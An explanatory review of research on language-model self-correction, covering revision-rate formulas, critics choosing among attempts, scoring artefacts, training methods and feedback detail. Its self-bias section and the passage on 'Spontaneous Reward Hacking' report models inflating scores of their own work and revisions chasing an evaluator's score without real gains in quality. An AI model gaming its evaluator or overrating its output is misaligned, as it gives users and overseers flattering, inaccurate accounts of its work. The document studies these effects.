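Many systems revise an answer several times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, describe a round of revision by two probabilities. The confidence level, CL, is the chance that a right answer stays right, and the critique score, CS, is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. CL is therefore 1 − h, and CS is r. If A is the accuracy before a round, then

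next accuracy = A·CL + (1 − A)·CS

If the two probabilities stay constant, accuracy settles at the level where a further round changes nothing. Setting the next accuracy equal to A and collecting the terms gives A·(1 − CL + CS) = CS, so

limit = CS / (1 − CL + CS)

In the earlier symbols, the limit is r/(r + h). Accuracy rises if it starts below the limit, that is, if 1 − p < r/(r + h). Subtracting both sides from one gives p > h/(r + h), the same threshold as for a single round.

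For example, two OpenAI models from the 2024 paper revised their answers to the same kind of school arithmetic problem. The final column gives the formula's result for their measured rates.

| Model | First accuracy | CL | CS | After one round | Implied limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 95.6% | 33.8% | 84.0% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 96.8% | 23.9% | 92.1% | 88.2% |

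The two models have almost identical limits, but GPT-3.5 Turbo improved because it started below its limit, while GPT-4 Turbo got worse because it started above. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the limit by CL − CS, which is about 0.73 for GPT-4 Turbo. As long as CL is larger than CS, further rounds only move accuracy closer to the limit, so they can't turn a loss into a gain. A reliable outside check that never rejects a right answer is worth aiming for because it raises both CL and the limit to 100%, even if the model rarely fixes a mistake.

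All of this depends on CL and CS staying constant. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, measured both rates in one round, used them to predict a curve, and compared it with five real rounds. They used eight models and eight sets of questions, though not every combination. The curves matched well by eye, but the researchers report no figure for the error, and they show steady rates for only one model, Llama-3-8B. When they started that model from sets of answers ranging from 0% to 100% right, accuracy converged on the same level each time. When they prompted it with "Are you sure?", accuracy on arithmetic fell towards a limit below its starting point, as the formula allows.

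Their usual prompt repeated the question and included the previous answer, so the good fit is evidence more about repeated answering than about criticism.

Other groups do report prediction errors. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated ten turns of repeated questioning on mathematics problems, and the simulated accuracy at the tenth turn was off by 0.38% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.76% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkovScale*, compared predicted limits with the levels one model reached on five mathematics tests. The average error was 2.88%, but it was at most 0.1% on three tests, so it must have averaged about 7% on the other two.

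The close matches may be weaker evidence for the theory than they appear. Once accuracy levels off, about as many answers go from right to wrong in each round as from wrong to right, so putting the rates from those rounds into the limit formula will reproduce the observed accuracy almost automatically. *MarkovScale* describes calculating a limit from the transitions observed during repeated revision, so its comparison may be partly circular. Using rates from a single early round, as in the 2025 test, is a harder test of the theory.

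A single pair of rates for a whole set of questions also hides large differences between the questions. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, give each question its own two probabilities. They had an open eight-billion-parameter model check and rewrite its solutions to competition problems for up to 80 rounds. On some hard problems accuracy quickly settled at a high level, on others it quickly settled with many solutions still wrong, and on one it was still rising slowly near the end. Wang and colleagues tried to predict separate rates for each question, but the predictions were so unstable that they averaged them over each test.

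Such differences would make the average recovery rate fall from round to round. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 have a 60% chance of being fixed in each round and 50 have no chance. The first round fixes 30, a recovery rate of 30%. If nothing else changes, the second fixes 12 of the remaining 70, a rate of 17%, so a forecast based on the first round's rate would be too optimistic.

### Choosing among finished attempts

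When a critic chooses between two complete attempts instead of prompting a revision, the system can lose a right answer only if the other attempt is wrong and the critic picks it. A perfect critic would never make that mistake, so h would be zero and every task with at least one right attempt would succeed.

Vasudev and colleagues estimated how much perfect decisions about when to intervene, or which run to keep, would help three agents that answer questions by searching and reasoning in several steps. If a critic intervened only in runs that would otherwise fail, success would rise by 4.0 to 7.7 points. Always choosing the better of two complete runs would raise it by 6.7 to 11.0 points. For these agents, starting a new run rescued more failures than correcting the original partway through.

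No real critic chooses perfectly. If the system would otherwise have used its first attempt, then choosing a wrong alternative over a correct first attempt is a disruption, and the same threshold applies. In another of Reitich's experiments, Llama 3.2 wrote two answers to each of 1,319 arithmetic problems and a second model, Qwen 2.5, picked one. Qwen recovered about 12% of the wrong first answers and disrupted about 1.6% of the right ones, which raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.0%.

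Part of that low disruption rate may come from the judge favoring whichever answer is listed first. Reitich gave the same judge four answers to each of 200 problems, either with the original answer first or in shuffled order. Shuffling raised the estimated disruption rate from 1.7% to 8.4% and the recovery rate from 25.5% to 34.9%. Overall accuracy fell from 79.5% to 77.0%, a difference of five problems that could be chance. Shuffling lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 59.3% when the answers differed but none improved on the original, and raised it from 46.4% to 64.3% when the original was wrong and a right alternative was available.

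An imperfect checker becomes less trustworthy as the agent finds a problem harder. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) calculates the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If a share a of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right attempt and a share e of wrong ones, that chance is

(1 − a)·e / (a + (1 − a)·e)

If a checker accepts every correct attempt and 5% of wrong ones, about 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong when the agent gets half of its attempts right. When the agent gets only one attempt in a hundred right, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. An answer that passes only after many rejections should therefore be treated with suspicion. Training on a reward model has a related problem, because it also selects strongly for whatever the reward model accepts.

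Requiring several approvals does not necessarily solve this. Liu and colleagues analysed a simplified version of a procedure that stops once a solution passes five checks in a row. If a wrong solution has an 80% chance of passing each check, it has a 33% chance of passing all five. They proved that when the chance of passing all five is at least as large as the chance of fixing a rejected solution, a run that begins with a wrong solution has at most an even chance of ending with a right one. They also tested the full procedure, which gives up after ten rejections in a row, and it solved two of nine hard problems. Revising regardless of the verdicts, then taking a majority vote over parallel runs, solved five.

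That result is also the best argument here for revision over selection, because selection can only return an answer that one of the attempts already contains. A majority vote over 128 ordinary attempts had failed on all nine problems, and revision solved five of them, including one that none of the 128 attempts got right. But revision took more than 10,000 model calls per problem (80 rounds of checking and rewriting in each of 64 parallel runs), compared with 128 attempts for the vote.

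Some systems combine the two approaches by keeping earlier versions of an answer. In *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026), a critic scores each revision, and the system returns to the previous version if the new one looks clearly worse. Removing this step lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 77.1% on the researchers' own set of 440 problems. However, the step relies on the same fallible critic, so it can also discard a good revision.

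### What the formulas leave out

The formulas take r and h as given, but both depend partly on the agent, so they are not fixed properties of the critic. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make "deeper" errors that resist correction, while weaker models make slips that are easy to fix. If so, as an agent improves, its failure rate falls towards the threshold, and the threshold rises because r is also falling.

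The wording of the instruction also matters. When Yang and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to look for errors in its arithmetic answers, instead of just asking again, CS rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but CL fell from 91.7% to 77.7%. By the formula, this lowers the limit from 84% to 68%. The model's first answers were 71% right, which is below the first limit but above the second, so the instruction to look for errors made the procedure reduce accuracy instead of improving it.

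Rates also change with the mix of tasks. Stav and colleagues suggest that revision broke so few right answers on their logic puzzles because the solutions are easy to verify. To measure the effect of changing the mix, Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems of five levels of complexity and used them to predict accuracy on new problems. When the new problems had the same mix of levels, predictions from a single pair of rates were off by 0.8 points on average. For sets of problems from a single level, the average error was 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8.

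Random variation between runs inflates both rates and distorts the threshold. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, it will fail about 50 on the first run. On the second, it will get about 25 of those right and fail about 25 of the ones it got right before. Both r and h then appear to be 50%, although the agent is no better or worse. The gains and losses cancel in the net change, but the threshold still comes out at 50%, because pure chance always puts it at the agent's own failure rate. A threshold measured without a control for chance is therefore biased towards the agent's current failure rate, and provides little information about how the critic would affect a better or worse agent.

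An agent's success rate can vary widely between runs even without a critic. One of Vasudev and colleagues' agents succeeded on 66%, 71% and 74% of the same 100 tasks in three such runs. In Hegde's experiment, a plain second attempt recovered 15.1% of failures, and telling the model what kind of mistake it had probably made raised this only to 18.5%, so most of the apparent correction came from trying again.

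Small trials add further uncertainty. Vasudev and colleagues recommend running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the critic before deploying it. An agent that is 90% accurate fails about five tasks out of 50, so a trial of that size would have to estimate r from about five failures.

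## Experiments in which a model revises its own answers

Early experiments on self-refinement reported large gains. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had three OpenAI models refine their own answers for up to four rounds, with no extra training or outside information. The refined outputs scored about 20 points higher on average across seven tasks, but the gain varied widely between tasks. These are some of the results for GPT-4, the strongest of the three.

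| Task | First output | After refinement |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replying in a conversation | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Making code easier to read | 27.4% | 56.2% |
| Making code run faster | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School arithmetic | 92.9% | 93.1% |

The conversation result looks more dramatic than it is because the two figures are shares of the same votes. A judge chose between the first reply and the refined one, so an even split would have meant no difference. GPT-4's refined replies won about three times as often as its first ones.

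Arithmetic barely improved because ChatGPT's feedback on its own answers was that everything looked good in 94% of cases, although a quarter of the answers were wrong. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five points.

### How the gains turned into losses

Other early studies used the known answer to decide when to stop revising, which built an outside source of that kind into the procedure. Huang and colleagues found that this rule raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense from 75.8% to 89.7%. But on such questions the rule simply gives the model another guess whenever it is wrong. Without the rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions halved after one round of revision.

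| Model and questions | First answer | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, common sense | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama-2-70B, arithmetic | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in the common-sense questions often look relevant, so an instruction to find problems makes the model more likely to switch to one. GPT-4 kept its first answer more often, and its accuracy fell less. The researchers also tried three wordings of the instruction on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-2. Every wording lowered accuracy, but by very different amounts. One round of revision lowered Llama-2's arithmetic accuracy by 4 points with one wording and by 18.5 with another.

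Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the conflicting studies and traced the successes to flaws in how researchers had tested revision. Some studies had used the known answer, as above, and others had started from a needlessly weak first prompt. For instance, studies of removing harmful content often had not asked for a harmless answer in the first prompt. In *Self-Refine*, some of the worked examples in the first prompt had wrong labels, while the revision prompt had suitable ones. They concluded that no major study up to May 2024 had shown a model improving its own answers through prompting alone under fair conditions, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

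Kamoi and colleagues also pointed out a problem with using web search in these experiments. If a system searches only when it revises, a better final answer may show only that searching helps, and the system could have searched before answering. Running code is a fairer kind of outside help, because there is no code to run until the model has written some. They urged caution about negative results too, because most studies that found no benefit had used simple critique prompts, and better prompts might have done better.

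### Which tasks benefit

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks that suit self-correction. They tested five newer models on seven sets of tasks, three of them word games and four with right answers. The logic puzzles were true-or-false, which made them easy to check. The table gives accuracy before and after revision.

| Model | Logic puzzles | Hard reasoning, open answers | Hard reasoning, multiple choice | Expert questions |
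|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 17.0% → 25.7% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 28.8% → 31.9% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 35.3% → 47.0% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 38.2% → 43.4% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.0% → 100% | 80.9% → 82.3% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

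"Gemini Pro" refers to Gemini 3 Pro Preview in the first three columns and the older Gemini 2.5 Pro in the last. None of the five is a leading model at the end of 2026.

Revision helped every model on the logic puzzles, where it removed about two thirds of the errors on average and rarely made a right answer wrong. The figures given earlier for right answers made wrong, at most 2.1% on the puzzles and up to 13.25% elsewhere, understate the difference between the puzzles and the other tasks, because they are percentages of all tasks, including those the model first got wrong. Of the puzzle answers that were right at first, revision made less than 1% wrong for four of the five models and 6% for Mistral. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it made 38% of the initially right answers wrong on the multiple-choice reasoning questions and 77% on the expert questions.

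Haiku's accuracy on the expert questions still rose, because only 11% of its first answers were right and revision fixed 12% of the wrong ones. A model mostly guessing would produce a similar pattern by swapping one guess for another, so the gains in the last column are weak evidence that the models found their mistakes.

To test their explanation more closely, Stav and colleagues had two other language models rate each of the many subtasks in the hard-reasoning set on how easy its answers are to check and how much reasoning it needs. Higher ratings on either measure went with larger gains, with rank correlations of 0.65 for ease of checking and 0.54 for reasoning (1 would mean the two orderings match perfectly). Recommending films scored low on both measures and was among the subtasks where models tended to gain little or get worse.

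The clearest failure came in Codenames, a game where a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to certain words and away from others. The model played both roles, gaining a point for each target word and losing one for each wrong word. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. A clue has no clear test of correctness, so the model had little reason to keep a good one when asked to reconsider. But the other four models improved at the game, and Stav and colleagues treat the failure as specific to this model and task. They suggest watching for such high rates of change as a sign that the revision prompt needs adjusting.

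Revision can make a model's answers worse even when they are easy to check. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested models on a puzzle in which the solver must make 24 from four given numbers with basic arithmetic. Kamoi and colleagues had named this puzzle as one where checking is easy, since anyone can work out whether the result is 24. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), initially solved 84.7% of the puzzles. After one round of the *Self-Refine* procedure it solved 52.0%, having lost 45% of its right answers. GPT-4o improved from 17.3% to 33.7%. Starting accuracy explains part of this difference, because R1 had far more right answers to lose, but it doesn't explain why R1 abandoned so many solutions it could have checked in one line.

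Wan and colleagues propose replacing the critique with an abstract description of the task. The model lists the task's variables and constraints, then uses this description to write a new solution. This worked better than having the model look for faults in its first answer. R1 solved 85.7% of the puzzles, and GPT-4o-mini went from 38.8% to 87.8%. The method still turned some right answers into wrong ones, on 11.2% of all puzzles for R1, but it corrected slightly more wrong ones.

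### Gains and losses that come from formatting

Wan and colleagues also tested a method in which the model checks its answer against a list of yes/no questions. With this method, the score of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 86.7% to 0% on the number puzzle. The model had just solved most of the puzzles, so it probably hadn't lost the ability entirely. The marking program may have failed to read the revised answers because of their format.

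Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, measured how often this kind of thing happens. A marking program has to find the final answer inside a page of text, and counts the answer as wrong if it can't. An answer may be unreadable because the model ran out of space before reaching its last line, or because it copied a placeholder from the prompt. If only the revision is readable, it looks like a correction. If only the first answer is readable, it looks like damage. Chen and colleagues therefore split the total change in accuracy into three parts:

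change in accuracy = net change where both answers are readable + right answers gained because only the revision is readable − right answers lost because only the first answer is readable

A nine-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 14.5 points from revision on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions where both the first and the revised answer were readable. About a fifth of the first answers were unreadable, and without two readable answers, it is impossible to tell whether the model changed its answer.

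The same effect can reverse the sign of a result. Chen and colleagues ran some tests twice, first with prompts that often let the revision run out of space, then with repaired prompts. Revision lowered a four-billion-parameter model's arithmetic score by 6.8 points with the original prompts and raised it by 1.0 point with the repaired ones. The readable pairs showed a loss of 0.3 points both times. But formatting doesn't account for everything. A two-billion-parameter model lost 21.3 points with the original prompts, and nine of those came from readable pairs.

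An unreadable answer might also hide a real change in the model's conclusion, so Chen and colleagues added a control. They kept the reasoning the model had already written and forced the model to finish with a valid option or number. This made every answer readable, and the nine-billion-parameter model's gain on the knowledge test fell from 14.5 points to 5.3, which is still well above 0.8. The remaining difference could come from real corrections among the answers that had been unreadable, or from the extra prompt, which gave the model another chance to answer.

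This may not explain the older losses. Huang and colleagues had added formatting instructions to their prompts so that a program could mark the answers more accurately, and in the yogurt problem GPT-3.5 clearly replaced a correct sum with a wrong one. Chen and colleagues' instruction was also gentler, telling the model to fix errors if needed and otherwise keep its answer. A model told to find problems may change far more answers. Still, the results from Chen and colleagues are a reason to check how many answers were unreadable whenever a study reports a large effect in either direction.

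Bilal and colleagues found a large gain in accuracy when a small model refined eight solutions before voting. When they left out the written critique and had the model simply rewrite its solutions, accuracy fell only from 58.0% to 55.6%, so the critique accounts for just 2.4 percentage points of the gain. The rest could come from further reasoning, more attempts, or rewritten answers that were easier for a program to read.

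### Weak models, strong models and the errors they make

When formatting effects are excluded, model size makes a clear difference in Chen and colleagues' data. They compared models on arithmetic, science questions and general knowledge. The two smallest, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, changed between 7% and 20% of their readable answers in five of six comparisons, and lost 2.3 to 5.3 points each time. Models with 4 and 9 billion parameters changed at most about 3%, so revision had almost no effect on them. Short trivia questions were an exception, with genuine gains of one to five points. The comparison covers only four models from one family, so it can't establish a general rule about size.

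Chen and colleagues tested whether models did better when they revised only the answers they seemed unsure of. They tried five measures of confidence, such as the probability the model gave to its answer. Better choices about when to revise could have helped the smallest models, but none of the measures separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to bring a reliable gain of even one point. For the larger models, even perfect choices would have added at most about 3.6 points over always or never revising, because revision changed so few answers.

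Small models also struggle to correct their own answers when they have far more help than a real system would give them. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw its own wrong reasoning beside the correct answer, wrote a hint that did not give the answer away, and then retried the question with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average. Even this overstates the benefit of the hints, because the models retried only questions they had got wrong, so no correct answer could become wrong, and some retries would have succeeded without a hint. Models that wrote longer hints gained less. Many of the long hints repeated themselves or added invented continuations of the problem.

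*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* reports that stronger models corrected a smaller share of their errors than weaker ones did, a result it calls the accuracy-correction paradox. Three models each attempted 500 of the harder school arithmetic problems, then had one chance to revise the answers they had got wrong.

| Model | First accuracy | Errors | Errors it recognised when asked | Errors it fixed |
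|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 57% | 5 (16.7%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10% | 43 (29.1%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 168 | 82% | 45 (26.8%) |

The evidence for a paradox is thin because DeepSeek made so few errors. Fixing three more would have brought it level with GPT-3.5, and the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%. The paper's explanation is that strong models make deeper errors, of understanding and logic. It classes 62% of GPT-3.5's errors as arithmetic slips, but only 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models classified their own errors. DeepSeek's percentages (44%, 33% and 22%) also can't describe all 30 of its errors, since 13 errors would be 43% and 14 would be 47%, but they exactly match a sample of nine.

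Stav and colleagues' results allow a rough check with newer models. On the hard reasoning questions with open answers, Gemini Pro was by far the most accurate model but fixed the smallest share of its errors, 9% against 14% to 24% for the others, which fits the paradox. On the logic puzzles it fixed all its errors, and on the other two sets the share it fixed was in the middle or near the top. The errors that remain for a strong model may well be hard to fix on some tasks, but the pattern is not general.

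The table's recognition rates also need careful interpretation. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% of its errors and fixed 29%, so it must have repaired many without identifying them as errors, perhaps by solving the problem afresh. GPT-3.5's 82% may overstate its ability as a critic, because the test used only wrong answers. A model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100% despite being useless as a critic.

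### Why a model's own score rises when quality does not

Many self-refinement systems have no right answer to compare with, as when a model improves a translation or an essay. They rely on the model's own score to tell them whether a revision is better. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested how far such scores can be trusted. They defined a model's self-bias as the average difference between the score it gives its own output and the true score:

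self-bias = average of (model's score − true score)

The main experiment used translations into English from four languages with relatively little training data, including Yoruba and Armenian. Six models each translated 100 passages per language, then marked the errors in their own translations and revised them over ten rounds. Each minor error subtracted one point and each major error five, and scores could range from 0 for a perfect translation down to −25. The system kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version.

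Self-bias grew in all six models. The test mostly estimated the true score by automatically comparing each translation with a reference translation, but a graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations by each of three models, before and after the ten rounds. The student's scores did not measurably improve for any of the three models.

| Model | Self-bias at the start | Self-bias after ten rounds |
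|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

In one example, the original describes a team's four-month-old mice, which used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4's first translation described four non-diabetic rats that had developed diabetes, getting the number, the animals' age and the direction of the change wrong. The human marker and GPT-4 both gave it −11. After two revisions, the sentence began with "Presently" and described the animals as "non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes". The human score was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

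The procedure itself causes part of this growth. Because the system keeps a revision only when the model's score goes up, the score can never fall. Suppose the first translation and its ten revisions are all equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed. The system will keep the version with the highest of the eleven scores, which will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. A scorer with no preference for its own work would become too optimistic in the same way. Comparing a model's scores with human scores also can't distinguish a preference for its own text from leniency towards all text.

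Scores and quality can rise together for a while. In another test, models wrote passages that had to include about 30 given words. About 2% of GPT-3.5's passages included all of them at first, and about 20% did by the fifth round. The share of complete passages then levelled off for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models' own estimates rose much faster than their results throughout. Omissions become harder to find as fewer remain. Xu and colleagues found that larger models and accurate outside feedback both reduced the bias. They also found that revision made text more fluent even when it did not bring the text closer to what the prompt asked for, which may help explain why judges of conversation preferred refined replies.

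*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024) examines a related problem in essay writing, reward hacking, which means raising a score without raising the quality it stands for. The same model, under different prompts, served as an evaluator that scored and commented on an essay and as a writer that revised it in response. People then scored the essays using the evaluator's criteria, so a difference in standards could not explain any disagreement. Over repeated rounds, the evaluator's scores rose but the human scores did not.

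The writer in this experiment reads the evaluator's comments, so its revisions can move towards whatever the evaluator rewards, including things that people don't value. Reward models create the same risk during training, but here it appeared within a single conversation, without changing the model's weights. A rising score over several rounds of self-refinement is therefore poor evidence of progress unless something outside the loop confirms it.

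### Training a model to correct itself

Models can also learn to revise through training. Kamoi and colleagues had already noted this exception in their survey, which found that models trained on large collections of corrections improved their answers on many tasks. Many of those collections held more than 100,000 examples, and building one usually required human work or a stronger model. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which uses multi-turn reinforcement learning to train a model to correct its own answers without being told whether they are right.

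Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had mixed results when they applied SCoRe to two open models. It raised Qwen3-8B's average score over ten tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and summarising from 60.9 to 64.0, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9 to 48.2. Ordinary self-refinement by prompting did better with both models, at 65.0 and 57.5. The SCoRe figures come from a rival team's version of the method, which may not perform as well as the original.

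Han and colleagues' own method, PASR, trains a model to revise while it is still working on an answer. The reward has a part that judges whether revising was worthwhile. For each question, the system also samples several answers without revision and finds their average accuracy. It then rewards or penalises the answer that contains a revision:

- +1 if it is clearly more accurate than that average
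- −1 if it is clearly less accurate
- −0.5 if it is about the same

The last rule discourages needless changes, which an ordinary prompt to find problems tends to encourage. PASR raised Qwen3-8B's average score by 8.2 points and shortened its output by 41.6%. It raised Qwen2.5-7B's average from 55.9 to 61.7. Training was essential, because the untrained Qwen2.5-7B fell to 40.2 when Han and colleagues only instructed it to revise as it went.

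Better self-correction may not have produced the whole gain. The training also rewards accurate answers directly, so the model may have become better at its first attempt. The reward for revision compares the finished answer with other answers to the same question, not with what the model would have written without the revision. An answer that is correct by luck can therefore earn the full point even if the revision did nothing to improve it. On Qwen2.5-7B, an older method that trains on examples of gradual improvement scored 61.6, almost the same as PASR.

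Reasoning models provide separate evidence because many of them check and correct their own work unprompted. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured this by planting errors. The researchers stopped each model about 100 tokens into a solution (a token is a word or part of one). Another model then inserted a mistake, such as a misplaced decimal point or a wrong operation, and the first model continued as if it had written the mistake itself. In one problem, the planted mistake was an overtime rate of 1.5 times normal pay. Llama 3.3 worked out the wage, noticed that the rate in the question was 1.2, and corrected the mistake. The table shows accuracy on school arithmetic.

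| Model | No planted error | With planted error |
|---|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96.4% | 89.3% |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 95.2% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% |
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% |

R1 recovered from nearly all the errors, and the larger ordinary models from a substantial share. QwQ's accuracy with a planted error fell to 24.0% when another model had written the beginning of the solution. Silver and colleagues suggest that whether QwQ checks for errors depends on the style of the text it is continuing.

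R1 recovered well from planted errors, but these are probably easier to notice than a model's own, since they contradict the question or the line before, and the model would have been unlikely to write them. A model that always suspects a mistake also has an advantage on this test, because every altered solution contains one. In Wan and colleagues' number-puzzle experiment, about 85% of R1's finished answers needed no change, and R1 lost almost half of its right answers when it revised them.

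## Experiments that vary what the critique says

An outside critic can send a model anything from a bare verdict to a complete correction. People gained more from feedback that included the correct solution, so the content of a critique may matter to models too. Borges, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Let Me Teach You*, brought the research on people to language models, including Kluger and DeNisi's finding that feedback often did harm. They argued that AI researchers had mostly guessed at what makes feedback useful, and they sorted its content into four kinds:

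- the learner's current performance, such as what is right or wrong with an answer
- the goal, such as the correct answer or an example solution
- instructions for the next attempt
- background, such as an explanation of a concept that the task involves

A bare verdict contains only a little of the first kind.

### A verdict with no explanation

Aneesh and colleagues also sent their chemistry model three messages besides the neutral review and the one saying its answer was wrong, again whether or not the answer was right. None of the five messages contained any chemistry. The table shows how often each message led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one after each of its three stages of training.

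| Message | After imitating a stronger model | After training on its own right answers | After preference training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The answer is correct | 2.5% | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| Review your work | 5.7% | 3.2% | 3.6% |
| There may be an issue | 10.6% | 7.8% | 11.7% |
| An evaluator marked it incorrect | 26.6% | 19.9% | 30.1% |
| The answer is incorrect | 31.0% | 21.5% | 32.3% |

The preference training round used pairs of right and wrong answers. When told its answers were incorrect, the model at every stage abandoned 22% to 32% of the right ones and corrected only about 6% of the wrong ones. Compared with a neutral review, the false and true verdicts together lowered accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage, 4.1 after the second and 9.2 after the third.

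The disruption rate rose by half between the second stage and the third, which suggests that preference training made the model more fragile. The comparison with the first stage is weaker evidence, since the rate was already 31.0% then. The loss grew from 3.7 to 9.2 points mostly because the model had more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to recover. With the first stage's rates and the final stage's accuracy, the loss would have been about 7.6 points.

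Aneesh and colleagues say that an ideal model would have ignored these messages. That standard is demanding, because the model could not know that the verdict was unrelated to its answer, and a reliable critic's verdict is good evidence. The low recovery rate is clearer evidence of a problem. The model usually moved from one wrong answer to another or kept the same one. However, it could see its previous answer but not the reasoning behind it, so it had little to check. The researchers trained the model only once and did not run this test on their larger one.

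In *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, Chang and Geng (2026) used only true verdicts. They gave six models 1,360 scenarios about cause and effect, then gave feedback on those where a model had mistaken a correlation for a cause. They either told the model only that the outcome was wrong or criticised its reasoning, for instance by noting that a third factor could explain the correlation. GPT-4 Turbo corrected 31% of its errors after the bare verdict and 91% after the critique of its reasoning. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25% and 78%.

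The other four models corrected about 90% or more of their answers after the bare verdict, which left little for an explanation to add. But that high rate may not be a strength, since every answer in this test was wrong and changing one could not lose a correct answer. Chang and Geng report that critique delivered with authority did more harm than good to GPT-3.5 and Gemini, two of the models that readily changed their answers.

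### Where the error is, what it is and how to fix it

In a further test in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the three models looked for the step where their own solution first went wrong, then received that location as a hint, which should make the error easier to fix if the location is correct. The number of errors fixed fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude 3 Haiku. The paper concludes that hints hurt all the models, but its counts show an increase from five to eight for DeepSeek-Chat, a difference too small to mean much.

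The hints were the models' own guesses, and the paper had no human record of where the errors were. A hint with the wrong location directs the model back to a correct step instead of the faulty one. The result is a reason for caution about unreliable hints, but the effect of accurate ones is still unknown.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, compared three levels of detail directly. They had a model plant errors in answers that OpenAI's o3 model had given to 500 difficult requests, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts lost its condition and would have deleted every account. Two models then tried to improve the damaged answers. The table gives the share of planted errors they fixed.

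| Message | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| No feedback, only a request to improve | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each extra level of detail helped both models. Even the bare verdict helped, unlike in the chemistry experiment, because every answer contained an error. The verdict was therefore always true, and the models could not turn a fully correct answer into a wrong one. Qwen gained many more points than Gemini, but it also had more errors left to fix. Instructions on how to fix the error removed 62% of the errors that Qwen would otherwise have left and 68% of Gemini's.

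Feedback from real users had a similar effect. In 1,000 examples taken from recorded conversations, Gemini resolved 89% of users' complaints when it saw the feedback and 70% when it did not. Qwen resolved 53% with the feedback and 26% without it. These figures are less certain than those for the planted errors, because a language model judged whether each fix had worked, and human annotators agreed with its judgments only a little more often than chance would predict. Their agreement was strong on the planted errors.

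Another common scoring method, asking a model which of two answers is better, would not have shown the benefit of feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a stronger Gemini model compare two revisions of each damaged answer, one made with feedback and one without. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge preferred the one made without feedback in 37.8% of cases and the one made with it in 27.2%. Some of those choices may be reasonable, because both revisions had often fixed the error. But in the 205 cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed it, the judge picked that revision just 54.6% of the time.

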